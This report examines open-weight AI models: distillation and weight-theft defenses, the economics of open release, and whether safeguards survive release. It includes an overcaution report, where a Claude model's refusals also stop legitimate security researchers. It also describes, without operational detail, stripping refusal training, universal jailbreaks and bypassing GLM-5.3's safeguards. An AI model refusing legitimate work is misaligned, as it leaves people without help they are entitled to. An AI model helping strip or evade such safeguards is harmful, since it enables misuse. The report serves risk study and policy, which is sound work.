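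Some of these protections burden ordinary users. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen answers less useful for training but also hides from customers some of what they need to see where the model went wrong. Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity, which is hard on people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot alter some earlier parts of a conversation, which limits what honest programmers can build. In February, Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers had exploited those accounts most often. Automatic detection will inevitably block some innocent customers.

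The most effective protection is to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But withholding a model deprives nearly everyone of its benefits, and a rival that can't collect its answers has more reason to steal its weights.

### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organization RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop attackers in the matching class and any lower class.

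| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
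| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer has to guard against all of them, so it needs several layers of protection. It can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people and programs reach them, watch for unusual behavior by staff, and hire outsiders to test its defenses. These measures slow down researchers, who need to work with the weights every day. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, but expects them to keep weights only inside data centers in future.

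A large model's size makes it harder to steal. A billion tokens of text take up only about 4 gigabytes. If a data center's outgoing connection were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, it could still send customers 2.5 billion tokens a day, but copying out a file as large as K3's would take about five months. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. The standard didn't cover state programs that specifically target the company, or highly sophisticated insiders.

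Companies are hard to place on RAND's scale. The FAR.AI speaker says developers' current levels are not public and can only estimate them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help attackers. But secrecy also makes it hard for governments and customers to tell whether a developer that calls its model dangerous protects it accordingly.

No company is likely to reach SL5 soon without outside help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first version of the requirements, and its goal is a system that could "plausibly" withstand the top state attackers. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more capable. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a developer whose defenses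 stay the same could drop a level as AI models get better at hacking.

### Known thefts

The best-known leak of model weights is still that of LLaMA in 2023, which happened after Meta had given the files to outside researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had posted a compressed version of an older, unpublished model. In both cases the weights leaked through people outside the company who had legitimate access, so protecting only the developer's own computers would not have prevented either leak.

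Mistral suffered a more conventional theft in May 2026. Hackers took 450 repositories containing its source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD's account doesn't mention model weights.

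No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a state would want to keep the theft secret and the victim might not notice it. A thief also has little reason to reveal a stolen model by selling access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for models that weren't already publicly available, which would include Mythos. A government could also benefit from a stolen model without selling access to it, for instance by using it to hack other countries' computers.

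Even perfect protection for weights would leave a developer's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 kinds of attack on such knowledge. It is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation.

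## Whether developers will keep releasing strong models

Most people who have the weights of a strong model have them because a company chose to publish them. Leaks and thefts have spread few models, and distillation helps only someone who is already training a model. Few companies publish models near the frontier. Most of these companies are Chinese, and any of them could stop. Open models will stay within months of closed ones only as long as publishing suits these companies.

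### Why a company gives a model away

A developer that publishes its weights loses some sales, but for some companies that loss is small. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it earns money when customers rent its computers to run a free model. Zhang reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, credits open models with raising demand for cloud services. Nvidia similarly gains from models that run on its chips.

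A company that uses AI heavily but doesn't sell it has other reasons to release a model. Outsiders improve the model and adapt it to new hardware, which saves the company some engineering work. A free model also puts pressure on rivals that charge for theirs.

By releasing its weights for free, a new developer can attract users who would not trust its hosted service. An American bank may refuse to send confidential data to a start-up in Beijing but be willing to run the start-up's model on its own servers. Fortune (2026) lists control over data among the reasons businesses are becoming more open to Chinese models, along with lower prices and easier fine-tuning.

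Some of these motives last longer than others. A cloud or chip company can profit from open models for as long as it sells computing. A start-up that uses open models to win users eventually has to charge them, which is hard when other companies can sell them the same model.

### Meta and OpenAI

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue because the company didn't rely on selling access to them. He also didn't want Meta's products to depend on a model that a competitor controlled. As Epoch AI recounts, he added that open models protect privacy, become safer through outside scrutiny, and improve when many developers work on them.

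Meta later moved away from this policy. It reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large open-weight model, in favor of a closed one. By April 2026 it was expected to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

Meta released the open versions within months. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that the company published a small model with 30 billion weights in August. In October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model. The ranking in that title excludes Chinese models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that Meta opened an existing model instead of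 training a new one for open release.

Many developers can use Muse Spark Open for free, but its licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". Meta now runs its own API, so Zuckerberg's argument that a free model doesn't reduce the company's sales is weaker than it was in 2024.

OpenAI depends on selling access, so it has more to lose from open release. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. This let OpenAI serve customers who needed to run a model on their own machines, while keeping its main product closed. A company with this strategy may keep publishing for years, but its open models will trail its closed ones.

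### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek did the most to make open release normal in China. Its founder's hedge fund initially funded it, so it could publish R1 without first working out how to earn money from it. Other companies followed, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that openness has become China's national strategy. In the first loop, cheap open models attract users, who improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. In the second loop, factories and robots that use the models produce data that competitors can't easily get. The Chinese government supports this by subsidizing access to models, and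 some regions have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. Either way, a developer without the chips to serve many more customers gives up little by releasing its model openly and letting other companies serve them. The first loop is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't automatically send anything back to Alibaba. Alibaba learns mainly from users who publish their work.

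Alibaba's cloud business gives it one of the strongest reasons to keep releasing its models openly, yet in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving toward closed releases. The newsletter writer aiproem reports in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* that Lin Junyang, the former head of Qwen, left after a clash with Wu, who wanted to earn more from AI. Lin reportedly believed firmly in open release. This account is partly hearsay, but shareholders could easily push a public company toward closed releases.

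### What the models earn

Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026). The table gives annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

| Developer | Annualized revenue in 2026 | Gross margin |
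|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | about 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | no figure |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | no figure |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | no figure |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | about 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | no figure |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | about 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | about 18% |

The revenue figures come from Epoch AI's study, as reported by Zhang, except for the lower DeepSeek figure, which is an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The margins also come from Rhodium, as reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The totals for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out much of what AI adds to the companies' advertising and cloud businesses.

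Low prices explain part of the gap. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the most expensive Claude models, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Chinese consumers also pay little for AI. In the first nine months of 2025, only about 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps paid, and the apps' gross margin was under 5%.

Open release also lets competitors sell a model without paying to train it, as Epoch AI documented in one case. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and began selling access on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, twelve competitors were selling the same model. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Use of the model grew 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%, which left it processing 70% fewer tokens per day than at the start.

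DeepSeek faces the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. If that share applied to all its customers, they would be spending roughly $6 billion to $12 billion a year on those models. That seems too high compared with the $11 billion that all six companies earn together, so the 8% estimate probably describes only part of the market.

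Investors are covering the gap between Chinese developers' costs and revenue for now. MiniMax's research costs in the first half of 2026 were 2.5 times its revenue. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of the year, about twenty times what they had raised in all of 2025. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market staying favorable. Rhodium expects state investment to keep going mainly to chips, so the government may not replace private investors if they lose interest.

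### Charging for open weights

Developers have begun looking for ways to charge for their models without closing them. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expects "paid weights", under which cloud platforms would pay to host a model. Until recently, the platforms usually paid nothing.

Kimi K3's licence requires hosts with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. According to a Reuters report that Zhang cites, Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on K3. Amazon has reportedly agreed to share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai.

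It isn't clear that such terms are enforceable, because US copyright law generally requires a human author and an automated process produces a model's weights. Moonshot would also struggle to find out who is selling access to K3 and how much they earn. The largest cloud companies may pay anyway, to avoid a dispute and get early access to the next model.

If paid weights work, they could keep open release going by giving developers a share of the revenue they now lose. Paid weights would do little to reduce misuse, because criminals can ignore the licence.

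### Whether models become a commodity

When buyers can get an equally good product from many sellers, the product is a commodity, and competition pushes its price down toward the cost of supplying it. If followers match each new model within months, the leaders may have too little time to recover what they spent on it. After K3 appeared, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raised the possibility that American frontier models would become expensive niche products.

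The argument depends on how much a leader earns before it loses its advantage. Suppose that a model costs *F* dollars to develop and brings in *R* dollars a month until a follower matches it *L* months later. If a share *m* of the revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, the leader recovers its spending when

*m* × *R* × *L* ≥ *F*

If a model costs $10 billion and the margin is 65%, the leader needs about $2.6 billion a month in revenue to recover that cost within a six-month lag, or $5.1 billion a month within a three-month lag. Training costs are rising, so the required revenue is rising too, even if the lag stays the same.

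So far the leading developers are earning enough. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion comes to about $5.4 billion a month, or $3.5 billion after the cost of serving customers. At that rate it would recover $10 billion in about three months, though the actual time would be somewhat longer because part of the revenue comes from older models. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, including the computers that serve customers, which leaves about $25 billion a year for everything else.

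OpenRouter's data give some support to both sides. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models processed 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November, up from 31% in early December 2025. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, so customers paid seven or eight times as much per token for them as for open models, compared with about six times as much in mid-2025.

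Closed models have lost some ground since mid-2025, when they took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. On another service for developers, run by the company Vercel, open models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). But both services attract developers who switch models easily, and Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude don't use it through OpenRouter. Fortune reports that spending records from the payments company Ramp show Anthropic and OpenAI still dominating AI purchases by American businesses, with at least a minor shift toward other models.

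These figures suggest that older abilities are becoming a commodity but the newest ones are not. The leading developers can keep charging high prices as long as their models keep improving and customers have work that older models can't do. If progress slowed, or if most customers decided that a six-month-old model was good enough, the commodity argument would become much stronger.

For now, open models create the most competition for the developers that release them. Anthropic has months before an open model matches its latest one, while competitors were selling Z.ai's own model within hours of its release. A developer whose main product is its model therefore has a strong reason to keep its next one closed.

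### If the leading open developers closed their models

If every company that publishes strong models stopped and nobody replaced them, the weights already in circulation would remain available, but a six-month lag would grow to about eighteen months after a year. The lag might grow a little more slowly because people could continue training the existing models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, though few outsiders have the skill and chips for that.

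If developers stopped releasing the weights of new models, ordinary users would notice little at first, since they could still buy access to the models. It would matter more to people who need the weights, including researchers, hospitals with private data, and criminals who want to remove safeguards. Defenders would also have more time to prepare.

One company that keeps releasing strong models is enough to keep the lag short, and it is unlikely that every developer would stop. If five companies each had a 70% chance of closing their next model and decided independently, the chance that all five would close is about 17%. If they all responded to the same event, it could be as high as 70%. A fall in Chinese technology shares or export rules from Beijing would affect several of them at once.

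If the Chinese developers stopped releasing their models' weights, the most likely replacements would be companies that don't depend on selling access to a model. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon all have reasons to release model weights. In early December, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's best model. If Amazon kept pace, the lag between the frontier and the best open-weight models would grow by months rather than years.

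New Chinese developers could also step in. The latest entrants include the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game company miHoyo. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares them to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games building their own language models. Xiaomi already had an open-weight model among the five most used on OpenRouter in July. These companies can fund their research from their other businesses, so they can afford to give models away for longer than a start-up can.

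A developer can also delay publishing a model rather than withhold it permanently, as Moonshot did with K3 and Meta did with Muse Spark. Z.ai lost most of its share of GLM-5.3-Flash in under three weeks, so even a delay of two or three months could protect much of a developer's revenue. If several leading developers delayed publication this long for commercial reasons, defenders would gain the same two or three months without a government requirement.

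## Whether safeguards survive release

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can use the time to make the model harder to misuse. But monitoring, filtering requests and answers, banning users and withdrawing the model work only while requests pass through machines the developer controls. Two protections remain in the published weights: the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the gaps in its knowledge where the developer left material out of the training data. People who have the weights can often undo the refusal training quickly. Restoring the missing knowledge has proved harder, at least in small models.

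Refusal training changes how a model responds but mostly leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for another purpose, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

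Companies that host open models can add filters. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images. Such a filter helps a host that wants to prevent misuse, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave it out.

### What current open models refuse

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability, so the two models differed much more in refusals than in skill. Opus's refusals also stop legitimate security researchers, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in it had suffered.

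Some closed models have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

Government tests of open models gave similar results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. SaferAI's count of zero refusals may therefore depend partly on which biology tasks it chose. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can bypass its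 safeguards.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training protects copies that run outside a hosted service. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, but the results are consistent with what the two government institutes found for earlier open models.

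### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Counting how often a released model refuses requests reveals little about what a determined attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two models as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

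The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to do well in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the biology version also with other open models.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
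|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | about equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
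| Professional hacking challenges | worse | not compared |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | both scored 0% | not compared |

The gains in biology came mostly from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The extra hacking training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and it usually failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. This suggests that a developer can't keep a model from becoming a good hacker just by leaving hacking exercises out of its training, because a model that gets better at long tasks of any kind will avoid many of these failures.

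OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These answers contributed to the decision to release the models.

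METR (2025) reviewed the experiments and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI at least partly addressed the six that METR considered most urgent. However, it never published the scores that would count as "High". OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore assess the experiments but not the standard OpenAI applied to the results. METR reviewed only the method, not whether OpenAI should release the model, and needed the company's approval to publish its review.

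It was uncertain whether o3, the model used for comparison, was itself below the "High" level in biology. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a critical online commentary on the release, put the chance that o3 had really reached that level at 35%, and the chance that gpt-oss had at about 25%. If o3 had reached it, a score below o3's would not have been very reassuring. The commentary predicted that the release would cause deaths through bioterrorism but would save more lives over the longer term.

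Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be too high or too low. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got better performance from gpt-oss than they did.

Comparing each new model with existing ones also lets small increases in danger add up. If every release is allowed to be 5% more capable than the best open model so far, no single release would look like a significant advance, but the permitted level would double after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In 2025, neither o3 nor gpt-oss could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By September 2026, according to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3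 could build complete working exploits on its own, so another model with that ability would now seem to add little risk.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported the results of such attacks before release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

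The filter worked in two steps. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and a small AI model then checked whether the flagged document was about a dangerous subject. A document about the philosopher Albert Camus would not be flagged. A notice telling people to cover their coughs to stop pathogens from spreading might be flagged, but it would be kept after the second step. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. The two-step filter added less than 1% to the cost of training.

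The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance on some versions of the test. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often far fewer.

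That is a large improvement over earlier methods, but it may not be enough. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. Other researchers spent over $200,000 creating a harmless stand-in for such material and its accompanying tests, an expense that could deter an amateur but wouldn't stop a government.

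Filtering also doesn't stop people from supplying the missing knowledge later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. An agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up, largely prevented the models from using supplied passages. But no combination of defenses in the study withstood further training together with supplied text. Filtering is therefore most useful against knowledge that an attacker would have trouble finding elsewhere.

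Filtering training data also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant doesn't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviors. Hacking will probably be harder to filter out than virology, because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

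OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is only weak evidence against filtering. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train the model, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made that cut. Removing all of the documents might still keep a model from learning much of a subject, even if half of them are enough to teach it most of what they cover. The result suggests that a developer gains little by removing only part of the material.

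Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model might be able to work out missing facts from related ones. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. The largest of those models had only 1.8 billion weights. Researchers also don't know which training documents produce which abilities, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right ones.

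Most frontier developers do some filtering of training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but removing whole documents also discards useful text, since an otherwise harmless page often contains a few unwanted sentences. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead. Some developers do not yet filter for individual harms by any method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and private data but leaves such filters for later.

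### Making a model harder to retrain

Some researchers go further and try to make a model resistant to learning a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered text and periodically added a step that made the models worse at predicting medical text. To bring a billion-weight model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting text they were supposed to handle well, but this trade-off improved with model size.

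It is hard to tell how well such methods would survive a determined attacker, because researchers test their defenses against different attacks and measure success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defenses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published six months later, still found little infrastructure for testing how easily people can tamper with a model.

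Even a very durable safeguard protects only the model that has it. An attacker who finds one model too hard to retrain can switch to an unprotected model of similar ability. Tamper resistance therefore matters most for the first open model with a dangerous ability.

### Releasing a model by degrees

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle way between publishing the weights and keeping them private. Under their plan, more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. Developers might share the weights of the most dangerous models only with verified users for approved purposes, much as some hospitals share medical databases with researchers. Shared standards would replace each company's judgment. The main weakness is that a verified user can leak the files, as happened with LLaMA within about a week.

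Delaying a release is simpler. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. The delay is a useful precedent, but two weeks gives defenders very little time, and the model's safeguards still failed most of Anthropic's tests in September.

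A developer could also publish a model that lacks a dual-use ability and offer a version with that ability only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a training technique that produces both versions. This approach would preserve most of the benefits of open release if attackers couldn't easily restore the missing ability.

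### What could justify publishing a frontier model

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* distinguishes arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities from arguing that it is safe despite having them. In biology, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have moved from the first argument to the second for their most powerful models. They rely on blocking misuse through their hosted services and on keeping the weights from extremists, and a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on either.

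A safety case for releasing a model's weights has to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after a capable attacker has retrained it and given it search tools and relevant documents. OpenAI could make a reasonable case for gpt-oss in 2025 because it was weaker than the best closed models. The argument would be much harder to make for a general-purpose frontier model in late 2026. Filtering the training data might eventually support such a case for biology, if its effects prove durable in very large models. Filtering is less promising for hacking, where much of a model's skill seems to come from general programming ability and reliability as an agent.

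A developer could also argue that an equally dangerous open model already exists. That argument can justify publishing a model that only matches the best open ones, but not one well ahead of them, as a true frontier model would be.

The remaining argument is that defenders have had enough time to prepare. This depends more on the world's defenses than on the model, so a developer can't establish it through its own tests alone. For a model that is good at hacking, the developer would have to show that defenders had fixed most of the serious flaws the model could find. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that defenders are still far from that point.

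## How much harm wide availability adds

Publishing a dangerous model does little extra damage if criminals can already do the same things with a search engine, a hosted model or an older downloadable one. The case against a release therefore depends on its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds. Researchers have measured parts of this risk for hacking and biology, and the two cases look quite different.

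### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of an open-weight model. It adapts them from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. The table applies the steps to one of the paper's cases.

| Step | Question | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
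|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already allowed it, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defenses | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms can remove known images, but the software is everywhere |
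| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can fine-tune a model to depict one particular person, and then non-experts can use it |
| 5. New defenses | How easily can society adapt? | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, but platforms can act against the images and against models tailored to make them |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Images may keep spreading on small or encrypted platforms |

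Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here, and cited several real incidents. They concluded in February 2024 that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and nobody was known to have succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Both assumptions need checking again after two and a half years of progress.

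They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the web. Such a study neither establishes nor rules out added risk. Some of the framework's many co-authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, though the steps don't favor either side. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

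### What to compare a release with

The size of a marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a crime would cost society $100 million a year without AI, and $130 million if only closed models existed. A developer publishes model A, and the cost rises to $150 million. Another developer then publishes the slightly better model B, and the cost rises to $155 million. Model B adds $5 million compared with a world that already has model A, while the two releases together add $25 million compared with a world that has only closed models.

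Developers usually compare a new model's risk with that of models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the American start-up Reflection, uses a 20-person trial to compare the biological risk of the company's open-weight model with that of Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues, discussing their own tests of gpt-oss, objected that under this approach small increases in risk can add up without any single release looking dangerous.

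Withholding model B would prevent only $5 million of harm, because criminals would go on using model A. That is a good reason not to blame the developer of B for the whole $155 million. But a government considering a rule for all developers could have prevented the full $25 million, so it needs the second comparison. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for this because it can use any baseline, including a hypothetical one. The objection therefore holds against always using the latest release as the baseline, and a developer could address most of it by also reporting results against a baseline from a fixed date.

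The harm from a release can also change afterwards, as users fine-tune the model and some find ways around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison on release day therefore can't settle how much harm follows. They propose agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger new tests.

### Why defenders can use the same models

Defenders have to worry about every usable flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, with full knowledge of how it is supposed to work, and they can watch their systems for signs of an attack.

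If attackers and defenders use the same model, who searches for flaws first matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 500 serious flaws and the model can find 400 of them. If the defender searches first and repairs all 400, the attacker is left with the 100 that the model is bad at finding. The attacker may still find a few by luck or by spending more, but the model has become much less useful for attacking that program.

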